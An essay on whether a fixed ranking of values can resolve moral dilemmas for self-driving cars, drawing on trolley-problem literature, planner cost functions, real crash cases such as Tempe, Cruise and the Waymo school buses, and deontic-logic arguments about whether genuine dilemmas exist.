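# Moral dilemmas and self-driving cars: can a fixed order of values resolve them?

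## What is a moral dilemma, and what would one look like for a self-driving car?

In the strict philosophical sense, a moral dilemma is a situation in which morality requires a person to do each of two things but she cannot do both, so she does wrong whichever she chooses. Philosophers disagree about whether such situations exist. The idea now has practical importance for the makers of self-driving cars, who have to decide in advance how a car will behave when every available manoeuvre breaks a rule or harms someone. Some engineers propose to settle these cases with a fixed order of values, which might put human life near the top and lane markings and punctuality further down.

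The philosopher Jason Millar described the best-known case, the tunnel problem, in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A self-driving car is carrying you along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across, trips, and lies in the entrance. The car can only go straight and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. Millar thinks the case has no obvious correct answer, and he is at least as interested in who should decide. He thinks passengers often should, much as patients decide about their own end-of-life care, and that designers who decide for them are being paternalistic.

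In the other, much more ordinary case, an obstacle blocks the lane and the only clear way round it crosses a solid line. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), written at the self-driving company nuTonomy, gives two versions. In the urgent one, the car is moving too fast to stop and will hit the obstacle unless it crosses a double solid line into empty road. In the slower one, there are four representative paths. Path *a* leaves the car stuck behind the obstacle. Path *b* stays inside the lane but passes closer to the obstacle than a set clearance. Paths *c* and *d* keep that clearance but cross the lane boundary, *d* by a longer route. Nobody is about to die here, but every path has some fault.

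Both cases remind people of the trolley problem, which grew out of Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot was examining the doctrine that a person may sometimes bring about a harm she foresees when she could not permissibly aim at it. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. She compared him with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both choose between one death and five, yet most people approve of the driver and are appalled by the judge. Foot's explanation was that the driver must injure someone either way and should do the least injury he can, while the judge would be injuring one person to aid others, and the duty to aid is weaker than the duty not to injure. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*,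 replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who would merely be letting the five die if she did nothing. Thomson thought that the bystander may still turn the trolley (she later changed her mind), which counts against any simple rule that killing one is worse than letting five die. Lillehammer, in a later collection of essays also called *The Trolley Problem*, points out that the problem proper is to explain why people judge two such cases differently. Foot thought it clear what the tram driver should do. Millar's tunnel case, which he calls a modified trolley problem, also forces a choice but has no second case to compare it with.

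### What makes a conflict a dilemma

A norm is a moral, legal or customary requirement on conduct. "Do not cross a solid line" and "do not injure people" are both norms. A value is what a norm protects or promotes, such as life, respect for the law, or getting passengers where they want to go. A normative conflict arises when two or more norms apply and the agent cannot obey them all.

A genuine moral dilemma is a normative conflict in which morality requires each of two acts, all things considered, and the agent cannot do both. "All things considered" means that both requirements still stand after every reason on either side has been weighed. Many normative conflicts are not genuine dilemmas because they have a plain solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* takes its first example of such a conflict from Plato. A man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is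 no longer in his right mind and now wants it back. The man ought to return what he borrowed, but he also ought to protect people from harm. The second requirement overrides the first, and he can return the weapon later.

Philosophers do not all define the term in quite this way. Sinnott-Armstrong's encyclopedia entry *Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes an unresolvable conflict between moral requirements from a situation in which every alternative is morally wrong. The two are equivalent if "wrong" means breaking a requirement that nothing overrides. But someone might hold that a person under two equally strong requirements may follow either without doing wrong, even though the conflict remains unresolved. The difference matters for a car because a coin toss could break a tie, but if every option is wrong, the toss would only determine who is harmed.

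Some apparent conflicts disappear once a rule's exceptions are taken into account. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) explains that British road rules generally forbid crossing double white lines at the centre of the road, but let a driver cross to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe. A parked van on such a road therefore creates no legal conflict if the other side is clear. The engineer Chris Gerdes makes a similar point about American law in Stanford HAI's *Designing ethical self driving cars*. In his view, a car that crosses a double yellow line to avoid hitting a cyclist, with nothing coming the other way, may have violated the traffic code without breaking the law. A car programmed only with the rule "never cross" will face a conflict that legislators had already resolved.

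A choice can be agonising and still have a right answer, so difficulty alone does not make it a dilemma. Robohub's *My autonomous car my safety* reports a reader poll on the tunnel problem, in which 64% would have the car go straight on and kill the child, while 36% would have it swerve. Almost half of the participants called the choice easy. A reader poll is weak evidence about the public at large, but this one illustrates that people can find a choice easy and still disagree sharply about it. Neither the ease nor the disagreement settles whether the option they rejected was also morally required.

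Uncertainty about the right choice is different from a genuine dilemma. Sensors may leave it unclear whether the shape in the road is a cardboard box or a crouching child, and an engineer may not know which of two duties is weightier. In either case there may be a correct answer that nobody knows yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls these epistemic conflicts, and both sides of the philosophical dispute accept that they occur. In a genuine dilemma, even an agent with perfect sensors and perfect moral insight would be unable to avoid doing wrong.

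People's interests can conflict without creating a moral dilemma. If a passenger wants to arrive on time and a resident wants slow traffic outside her house, it does not follow that anyone has two duties she cannot both fulfil. Duties can also conflict between people without creating a dilemma. Suppose two ambulance drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, each with a patient who needs to cross first. Each driver has one clear duty, but they cannot both succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this an interpersonal conflict, as opposed to a dilemma for a single agent. In the tunnel case, the passenger's and child's interests conflict, but the case becomes a candidate for a dilemma only because one party, whoever decides how the car behaves, seems to owe both of them the same thing.

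That last feature also sets the tunnel apart from the blocked lane, where two different norms compete, one about collisions and one about lines, and it makes sense to ask which matters more. In the tunnel, the norm against killing applies to both options, and a norm can't be ranked above itself. To choose between the options, the designers would need another value, such as a special duty to passengers or to children. Philosophers have long disputed whether cases with this symmetry are genuine dilemmas.

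### How a planner chooses a path

The planner is the part of a driving system that compares possible paths and picks one. Waymo, a robotaxi company, says its cars use cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to locate themselves on a detailed map and detect nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The software predicts the many paths each of these might take, then works out a trajectory for the car. A trajectory specifies where the car will be at each moment, so passing a van slowly and passing it fast are different trajectories even along the same path. The system repeats these steps many times a second. One research planner examined in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) computes a new trajectory at every control cycle, even when the old one would still work.

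To compare trajectories the planner needs a score, which engineers usually write as a cost to make as small as possible. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter by the engineers Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, starts from a very simple one. Take the path the car is meant to follow, choose *N* moments in the near future, predict how far the car will be from that path at each moment, and add up the squares of the errors:

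J = C₁ (e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²)

Here e₁ to e_N are the errors and C₁ sets how much they count. The controller chooses the steering that makes J smallest. Other aims are included as further costs. For instance, the planner in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) has costs for the path's length, smoothness, and clearance from obstacles, and for entering areas that traffic rules prohibit.

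A self-driving car's behavior can depend heavily on the numbers its engineers choose. Suppose a car is waiting behind a broken-down van, the oncoming lane is empty, and the planner counts only two penalties, one point for each second of delay and 30 points for crossing the line. The car will cross as soon as it expects to wait more than 30 seconds. If an engineer changes the 30 to 3,000, it will cross only if it expects to wait more than 50 minutes. Gerdes and Thornton work through a similar case in their chapter in *Autonomes Fahren*. If crossing either lane boundary carries a very high penalty, or if the boundaries are hard constraints (limits that no path may break), the car stops behind the obstacle. That may be the safest result for the car itself, but it strands the passenger and leaves a bigger obstacle for everyone behind.

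The score can also determine whose safety counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives one planner a choice of three risk costs. The egoistic cost includes only the risk that other road users pose to the car, the altruistic cost includes only the risk that the car poses to them, and the collective cost averages the two. The rest of the planner can stay the same. An engineer who picks one of these costs is deciding how much weight to give the passenger's safety relative to that of other road users.

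Current robotaxis rely on more than a short list of hand-written penalties. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectories, and a separate onboard layer that checks them. The model learns partly in simulation, where its actions earn rewards or penalties. This makes the scoring harder to inspect, since much of it ends up in the model's learned parameters. But people still decide what earns a penalty in training and which trajectories the checking layer should reject.

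Most of the moral choice comes well before the crash. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argued early on that a car able to predict alternative crash paths and select among them is making a decision with a moral component, even if none of its engineers thought of it that way. A human driver has a fraction of a second and can claim to have acted on instinct. The engineers, as Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* observes, have hours in the safety of an office, and courts will expect them to account for how they used that time. The philosopher Geoff Keeling calls the question of which values the car's decision-making algorithm should reflect "the moral design problem". If the tunnel is a dilemma, it is primarily one for designers and regulators. They face it without knowing who the passenger or the child will be, and their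 answer will apply to every similar tunnel.

### Fixing the order of values in advance

A value standard is a measure or ordering of values, fixed in advance, that determines which option is better when norms conflict. It can take three forms.

In a strict ranking of values, any gain on a higher value outweighs all gains on lower ones. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks avoiding collisions first, then not crossing a solid line, then not crossing a dashed one, with speed rules lower down. In one scenario, its planner therefore stops the car rather than changing lanes.

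Weighting adds the values into a single score, so enough of a lesser value can outweigh a greater one. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) normally combines risk, mobility and comfort in this way, so avoiding a long enough delay could in principle outweigh a slightly higher risk in passing the van.

A partial ranking leaves some pairs of values or options unranked. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) allows two rules to be incomparable, meaning that neither has priority and they are not equal in rank. In the slower version of the blocked lane, Censi and colleagues put getting past the obstacle at the top and a short route at the bottom, with clearance and lane-keeping in between but not ranked against each other. All three ways past the van then rank above stopping behind it, and *c* ranks above *d* because it is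 shorter. The ranking does not settle whether to squeeze past inside the lane or cross the line, and Censi and colleagues leave that choice to whoever builds the car.

They also treat every situation as having a solution. When all the outcomes are terrible, they write, the car "must keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option". This is hard to argue with as engineering, since a car at speed will end up somewhere whatever its software does. In the urgent version of the blocked lane, a ranking that puts avoiding collisions above obeying lane lines sends the car across the empty road, and it is hard to think of anyone who would have a complaint. A rule that put people outside the car before people inside it would settle the tunnel case just as firmly, but the passenger would die. Whether a value standard selects an act is a separate question from whether that act still wrongs somebody.

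## Do self-driving cars meet such dilemmas on real roads?

Self-driving cars meet something like the blocked lane every day. Philosophers dispute whether they will ever meet the tunnel, and much of the writing on the ethics of these cars is about whether such invented cases are worth discussing. In these cases, usually called trolley cases, the car has exactly two options, its software predicts the outcome of each with certainty, and somebody loses either way. Critics object that such cases rarely happen, that real driving is full of uncertainty, that the choice does not belong to the car, and that some researchers treat a thought experiment as a test to be passed. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) is the fullest defence of trolley cases, though it concedes more than its title suggests.

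### How often could a car have to choose a victim?

Waymo reports that its robotaxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.01 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo calculates that this is 55 fewer crashes, a 95% reduction, which leaves about three, regardless of who was at fault. Even if all three were forced choices between victims, which is a very generous assumption, that would be one in 90 million miles. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year would take almost 7,000 years to drive that far.

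Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's rate of serious crashes, applied to all US traffic, would mean over 30,000 a year. If one in a thousand of them offered a real choice of victim (a pure guess), there would be about 30 such choices a year. This extrapolation is crude. The figures are Waymo's own, though it builds them from crash reports that federal rules require it to file. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Crash counts also miss any forced choice that ended in a near miss. Still, ordinary crashes look nothing like the tunnel dilemma. Of the roughly 180 Waymo crashes with a reported injury, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles and 7 involved pedestrians.

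Forced choices are probably much rarer than serious crashes. Keeling reports an argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that a car travelling fast enough to face a trolley case probably lacks the control to decide who gets hurt, and that it is unlikely to face one at speeds where it could make a meaningful choice. Rebecca Davnall goes further in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, arguing that the car should make its best emergency stop. A tyre has limited grip, and steering uses some of what braking needs, so a car that swerves slows down less quickly and may lose control.

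Braking will not resolve every dilemma. Keeling mentions Goodall's example of a bus that swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge, and stopping does little good if the bus keeps coming. But Keeling's argument does not depend on such examples, since he also asks what would follow if no car ever met a trolley case.

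According to Keeling, the critics argue that trolley cases are irrelevant to how engineers should design cars because these cases bear on what morality requires when a car must harm someone, and cars will never be in that position. He points out that the argument also needs the premise that a type of case matters only if cars will actually encounter it. He thinks this premise is false, and compares trolley cases to ideal gases. No real gas consists of particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy, but the law for such a gas, PV = nRT, still predicts fairly well how the pressure of a real gas changes when it is heated or compressed.

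Keeling thinks trolley cases can expose a false principle. He criticises a remark by Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm, which he takes to mean that only harm matters morally. He imagines a motorcyclist skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcycle will hit and kill the crowd, but if the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, only he will die. If only harm mattered, the car would have to hit him. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so the difference between doing harm and allowing it seems to matter too.

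This is a good counterexample to the principle, but De Freitas and his co-authors probably don't hold that principle. Someone can call avoiding harm the main goal and still accept limits on how a car pursues it. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* makes the more practical complaint that arguments from these dilemmas are too contrived to be useful, are a poor method for deciding questions of safety, and should not inform engineering or policy. The gas analogy is also weak in one respect. Physicists trust the ideal gas law because they have measured how far real gases depart from it, but nobody can measure how far a moral principle drawn from trolley cases departs from the truth about traffic. So rarity doesn't make trolley cases irrelevant, though it is a good reason for a company to spend most of its safety budget elsewhere.

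### Does uncertainty change the moral question?

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, start with an example that resembles a trolley case. A heavy truck veers into the path of a self-driving car with five passengers. A head-on collision would kill all five, and the only escape is onto the pavement, where the car would kill an elderly pedestrian. They then add details that make these outcomes uncertain. The car cannot determine the truck's weight, because the truck may be carrying a load. The truck driver might brake half a second before impact. The passengers' chances depend on their age, their health and their seat belts, and the pedestrian might step out of the way. Many people who would forbid a swerve that was certain to kill the pedestrian might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five. Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about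 risk is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes.

Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk. The car does not know which of several possible situations, ω₁ to ωₙ, is the real one. Its credence cr(ωᵢ) is how likely it takes each to be, and the utility u(xᵢ) is the moral value of what the action would bring about in that situation. The best-known rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

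cr(ω₁)u(x₁) + cr(ω₂)u(x₂) + … + cr(ωₙ)u(xₙ)

He argues that trolley cases are only about u. They help establish what makes an outcome better or worse, and that question is the same whether or not the outcome is certain.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in the truck case an engineer thinks killing the pedestrian is ten times as bad as letting one passenger die. If every death were certain, the car should stay in its lane, since letting all five passengers die scores 5, which is less bad than the 10 for killing the pedestrian. But if staying has a 40% chance of killing all five and swerving has a 10% chance of killing the pedestrian, the expected scores are 2 for staying and 1 for swerving, so the car should swerve. The decision changes because of the probabilities, even though the engineer's view of killing is the same in both cases.

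This reply works as long as the badness of a risk is simply the badness of the harm multiplied by its probability. But many people think it can be wrong to expose someone to danger even if he comes through unhurt, especially if he gains nothing from the trip. Keeling could include that in u, since he allows outcomes to cover facts about how the car acted as well as who was hurt. The trouble is that a case with certain outcomes would never reveal it. Trolley cases can therefore supply part of the utility function and will be silent on the part that concerns risk itself. (Small probabilities also cause special difficulties for strict rankings.)

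Critics also complain that trolley cases leave out who caused the danger and what a manufacturer owes its own passengers. Keeling answers that a factor such as letting someone die is either morally relevant or it isn't, whatever other factors are present. That seems too quick, because a factor can be relevant in general but count for little in a particular setting, as when the person the car would let die has deliberately jumped in front of it. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, a reply to the critics, more fairly places the burden on them to say which difference between a trolley case and a real crash prevents conclusions about the first from applying to the second. Responsibility for the danger is sometimes such a difference.

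### Whose decision is it?

In a trolley case, the bystander at the switch has seconds to decide alone, while a car's designers decide long before any crash. Nyholm and Smids add that lawyers, manufacturers and ordinary citizens also have a stake in the decision, and that all of them can consider anything they like. These people also have to settle who will be responsible for the result, a question trolley cases leave out by design.

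Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way the software works. She expects most self-driving cars to use some version of a partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, the system cannot directly observe the true state of the road. It keeps a probability for each possible state, revises those probabilities with each new observation, and picks the action with the best expected reward over time, counting later rewards for less. The car therefore makes a long series of small adjustments, with no single moment of decision. To teach such a system to handle a trolley case, engineers would have to run it through hundreds or thousands of them and tell it each time which answer was right. If they don't already know the right answer, they can't get it from the mathematics. Roff thinks it is absurd to say the car has a duty not to kill, but sensible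 to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

Keeling accepts that the objection is decisive against what he calls collision optimisation algorithms, which take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. The philosopher Derek Leben designed one that compares everyone's chances of survival under each action, then picks the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. A real car will seldom know those chances, or even how many people are involved. Keeling defends a more modest use of trolley cases, based on the distinction utilitarians draw between a method for making decisions and an account of what makes actions right. A utilitarian can believe that only the consequences matter without wanting people to calculate them for every decision. Similarly, the distinction between killing and letting die can guide a car's designers even if the car contains no rule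 about it.

Some planners use explicit rule hierarchies, and Waymo pairs its learned model with a separate layer that checks the trajectories. Designers can build a rule derived from moral argument into such systems, provided the car can recognise when the rule applies. One premise of the exchange between Himmelreich and Keeling is therefore out of date. Himmelreich worried that trolley cases suit "top-down" systems with explicit rules, while engineers were moving to neural networks that learn from examples, and Keeling agreed.

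Himmelreich also thinks that trolley cases call for a moral answer when society needs a political one. People disagree deeply about right and wrong, so a standard for every car on the road has to be one they can accept. Keeling replies that broad acceptance is necessary but not enough. A majority might accept an immoral rule, and its immorality would still be a reason to reject it. He concedes, though, that the problem has "a social choice element". This matters in practice because even a sound moral argument does not give a manufacturer the authority to impose its conclusion on other road users.

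*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) criticizes the use of thought experiments as benchmarks. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of data plus a way of scoring a system on it. Some researchers have used people's answers to trolley cases as the data, so a car's software scores well if it chooses as most people would. LaCroix calls this a category mistake, because the score measures agreement with opinion and a dilemma has no built-in right answer. He thinks the purpose of such cases is to find out which feature of a situation changes people's intuitions.

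Keeling escapes this criticism in part, since he never proposes to grade cars. But he treats intuitions about the motorcyclist as evidence that a moral principle is false, while LaCroix thinks they support only a conditional claim about what might explain those intuitions if you have them. That dispute is about moral philosophy in general, and studying self-driving cars won't resolve it. Nyholm has since become friendlier to the comparison he criticised. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), he argues that it is bound to be useful at least indirectly, because listing the differences helps to show what matters about real crashes. This is true, but it is a weak defence because the same could be said of many bad comparisons.

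### The ethics of ordinary driving

Himmelreich writes in The Conversation that engineers at Stanford's automotive research centre spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk, not on whose life it should save, as he had expected when he joined. The crosswalk question was harder than he had thought, because any car moving faster than walking pace may be unable to avoid a child who runs out at the last second, yet nobody would accept walking pace everywhere. He says that "algorithms become policy" because an engineer balances safety against speed for a whole fleet, whereas a human driver does so by feel and only for her own car.

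Small differences in speed can determine whether a car hits a pedestrian, and how hard. Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. At 20 mph the car stops with more than three metres to spare. At 25 mph it hits the child at about 4 mph, and at 30 mph it hits her at about 18 mph. The outcome depends mainly on the car's approach speed, because little can be changed once the child appears.

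Something close to such a dilemma happened in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. A child ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near an elementary school at drop-off time, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph but still hit the child at under 6 mph, causing minor injuries. Waymo said an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street full of children. The car may have braked better than an attentive human would have and still have been going too fast.

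Other routine choices move risk from one person to another. A car that gives a cyclist more room drives closer to oncoming traffic. In 2014 Google patented a system that would make a car travelling between a large truck and a small car shift towards the small car. Each shift is tiny, but over millions of miles the drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes, without anyone having asked them. On a highway where everyone is speeding, a car that keeps to the limit makes others overtake it, while one that keeps up with traffic breaks the law and makes any crash more severe. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that cars distribute risk in this way in regular traffic whether or not anyone intends it, and that "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the problem. That seems a fair answer to Davnall, whose emergency stop covers only the last second or two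 before a crash.

Copying human drivers would not settle these questions either. Himmelreich cites research in Portland, Oregon, which found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer. A system that learned from such drivers when to yield would probably learn their bias too.

Most of these are ordinary normative conflicts, in which safety, speed, law and fairness favor different choices. Hardly any look like genuine moral dilemmas. A sensible speed past a school is a compromise, and a company that picks one has not obviously wronged anybody. But with enough cars and enough schools, a child will eventually be hurt whom a slower car would have missed, and the company knew that when it chose the speed.

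In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, De Freitas and colleagues, including Andrea Censi, who also worked on the rulebooks, propose replacing dilemmas with practical driving tests. According to the trade publication Inside Autonomous Vehicles, their criteria are that driving should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. These criteria are more useful to an engineer than the tunnel dilemma, but they can conflict with one another, as comfort and safety did in the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian.

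### Tempe, San Francisco and the school buses

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at a little over 40 mph. It could have stopped in about half that time. But the software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. LaCroix notes that it also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. The safety operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone.

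The conflict arose 1.2 seconds before impact, when the system detected an imminent collision but delayed braking for a full second. Uber had built in the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently, which is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous if someone is close behind. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would slow the car only gradually and sound an alarm for the operator, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

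A ranking with human life at the top would not have helped the software recognize the woman as a person rather than a bicycle or an unknown object. Better tracking would almost certainly have saved her. But a ranking might have changed the design, because engineers who took seriously that life comes before comfort would have struggled to justify a rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable. That rule was a bad answer to a question about unavoidable harm, though no one had to choose between two victims.

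On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and lost track of her, although a side camera showed her legs.

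Two norms applied. After a collision, a car should clear the road so that it does not cause another, and it should not move while someone may be underneath. The second is clearly more important, but the car broke it because its software did not register that anyone was there. Better perception would have prevented the dragging. So would a more cautious rule with the same perception, under which the car stays put if a pedestrian was nearby just before a collision and the system can no longer find them. Cruise recalled its whole fleet that November and changed the software so that cars would remain stationary after collisions of this kind. But many collisions are trivial. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A fleet that stopped and stayed put after every bump would block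 many streets, sometimes in front of ambulances.

The school bus cases are more puzzling, because the law had already settled the conflict. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, however long the wait. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove round the front of it while children were getting off. Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving, and that the car couldn't see the lights or the stop arm. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that school year when Waymo cars illegally passed its buses, once while a child was still in the road. Some of these violations happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. The company recalled about 3,000 cars in December, and the district reported more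 violations after that.

The car might seem to have behaved reasonably to someone who saw only a large stationary vehicle in the way, since a car should go round a broken-down van. In the slower version of the blocked lane, Censi and colleagues even rank getting past the obstacle first. The same order would send a car past a school bus if the software classified the bus as an ordinary obstacle. Where the bus's lights really were hidden, a better view or a rule to wait beside any stopped school bus would have kept the car still. Where the lights were in plain sight, Waymo's engineers had to find out why the software drove on anyway. Ranking children's safety higher would not have helped if it was already first.

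## Do genuine moral dilemmas exist?

In the Tempe and San Francisco crashes and the school bus cases, the car had a better option and failed to take it. In a genuine moral dilemma, every option would involve wrongdoing, and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether such dilemmas are possible. Until then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinkers as different as Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross had assumed that an adequate moral theory would rule them out. If they were mistaken, even the best ranking of values will sometimes require an act that wrongs somebody.

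### Conflicts between norms and within a norm

The standard example of a conflict with an easy answer is Plato's case of whether to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone mad. Jean-Paul Sartre described a harder one. A student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940 wanted to avenge him and fight for the Free French. But his mother lived with him, and he was her only consolation. He believed he ought to go and also ought to stay. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells a mother that one of her two children will be killed and that she must choose which. If she refuses, both will die.

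Plato's borrower and Sartre's student each face two different norms, so a strict ranking, in which the higher norm always overrides the lower, would settle which one to obey. Ross thought that no such ranking was believable for most pairs of norms. Preventing a serious harm matters more than keeping a trivial promise, but keeping an important promise can matter more than preventing a slight harm. This counts against a strict ranking, though a weighting could allow for the size of the harm and the importance of the promise.

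Sophie's case is difficult for both kinds of standard. As in the tunnel case, the same norm applies to both options, so ranking the norms cannot settle the choice. Any weighting that treats the children equally gives both options the same score. Philosophers call such cases symmetrical, and they can arise without a sadistic guard. Greenspan (1983) discusses an example from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, in which a doctor has two patients who need him equally and can save only one.

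A defender of dilemmas has to show that there is a real requirement on each side and that neither overrides the other. For the requirements, Sinnott-Armstrong suggests asking whether it would be wrong to neglect one option if no moral reason favoured the other. If the guard had threatened only Sophie's son, she would plainly have had to save him, and the same goes for her daughter. The symmetry is then the reason to think that neither requirement overrides the other. (Some defenders add that very different requirements, like the student's, may be incomparable.)

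Opponents reply that an example can show only that we don't know the answer. McConnell (1978) points out in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* that a historian may have evidence for two conflicting hypotheses without concluding that neither is correct. This is a good reply in the case of the student, who cannot tell how much use he would be to the Free French, but it is less convincing in the case of Sophie, who could know everything about her situation and still have no reason to prefer one child.

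### From "each" to "both"

Many opponents think that logic alone can rule dilemmas out. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, OA means that the agent ought, all things considered, to do A, and ◇A means that she can do A. The symbol ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". A dilemma consists of three claims:

1. OA: she ought to do A.
2. OB: she ought to do B.
3. ¬◇(A & B): she cannot do both.

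These claims don't contradict one another. To derive a contradiction, opponents add two principles that look harmless. According to the agglomeration principle, someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. According to "ought implies can", morality never requires what a person cannot do. The argument continues:

4. (OA & OB) → O(A & B), by agglomeration.
5. O(A & B) → ◇(A & B), because "ought" implies "can".
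6. O(A & B), from 1, 2 and 4.
7. ◇(A & B), from 5 and 6.

Line 7 contradicts line 3. Sophie ought to save her son and ought to save her daughter, so she ought to save both, which means she can save both. But the guard has made sure that she can't.

Anyone who believes in dilemmas must therefore reject agglomeration or "ought implies can". Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), as did Bas van Fraassen in 1973, while E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected "ought implies can". Williams argued that someone who understands such a conflict thinks he ought to do each of the two things, but not that he ought to do both, just as he is able to do each but not both. Beirlaen (2011) quotes this argument at length in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*.

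That is a fair description of how people think in a conflict, but elsewhere they rely on agglomeration all the time. In an example Beirlaen borrows from the logician John Horty, Smith ought by law to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. Everyone would conclude that he ought to perform alternative service, but that conclusion requires combining his two obligations, which Williams no longer allows.

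Beirlaen proposes restricting agglomeration to obligations that a person can fulfil together. If Mary has promised to meet one friend at the gym at seven and another at the airport at ten, she ought to do both. If she has promised to be in both places at seven, she ought to keep each promise, but it does not follow that she ought to keep both. Smith can refuse to fight and serve in another way, so the inference about him still holds. The restriction matches how people reason about promises, though opponents may object that its only purpose is to keep genuine dilemmas possible.

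### Requiring and forbidding the same act

There is another argument against dilemmas that does not use agglomeration, so Williams's reply leaves it standing. It relies on a principle that logicians sometimes call inheritance. If doing X makes Y unavoidable, and a person ought to do X, then she ought to do Y. In symbols, with □ for what is unavoidable, this is □(X → Y) → (OX → OY). The argument also needs the principle of deontic consistency, OA → ¬O¬A, which means that morality never both requires and forbids the same act. It runs as follows:

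1. OA: she ought to do A.
2. OB: she ought to do B.
3. □(B → ¬A): doing B rules out doing A.
4. O¬A: she ought not to do A, from 2 and 3 by inheritance.
5. ¬O¬A: it is not the case that she ought not to do A, from 1 by deontic consistency.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. Sophie ought to save her daughter, which she can do only by not saving her son, so she ought not to save him. But she also ought to save him.

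Deontic consistency is hard to give up because it follows from two claims that look true by definition: whatever is obligatory is permissible, and an act is permissible just when there is no obligation to refrain from it. Lemmon, who defended dilemmas, thought that a deontic logic without it would contain only truisms and paradoxes. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, thinks that paradoxes that rely on deontic consistency have firmer foundations than the one that relies on agglomeration. The same view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia.

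Defenders more often give up inheritance, and they have reasons unrelated to dilemmas. Suppose you ought to help a man whom robbers have injured. You can do this only if robbers have injured him, so inheritance leads to the absurd conclusion that it ought to be the case that they did. But McConnell lists van Fraassen among the defenders who accept inheritance, so van Fraassen has to reject deontic consistency instead.

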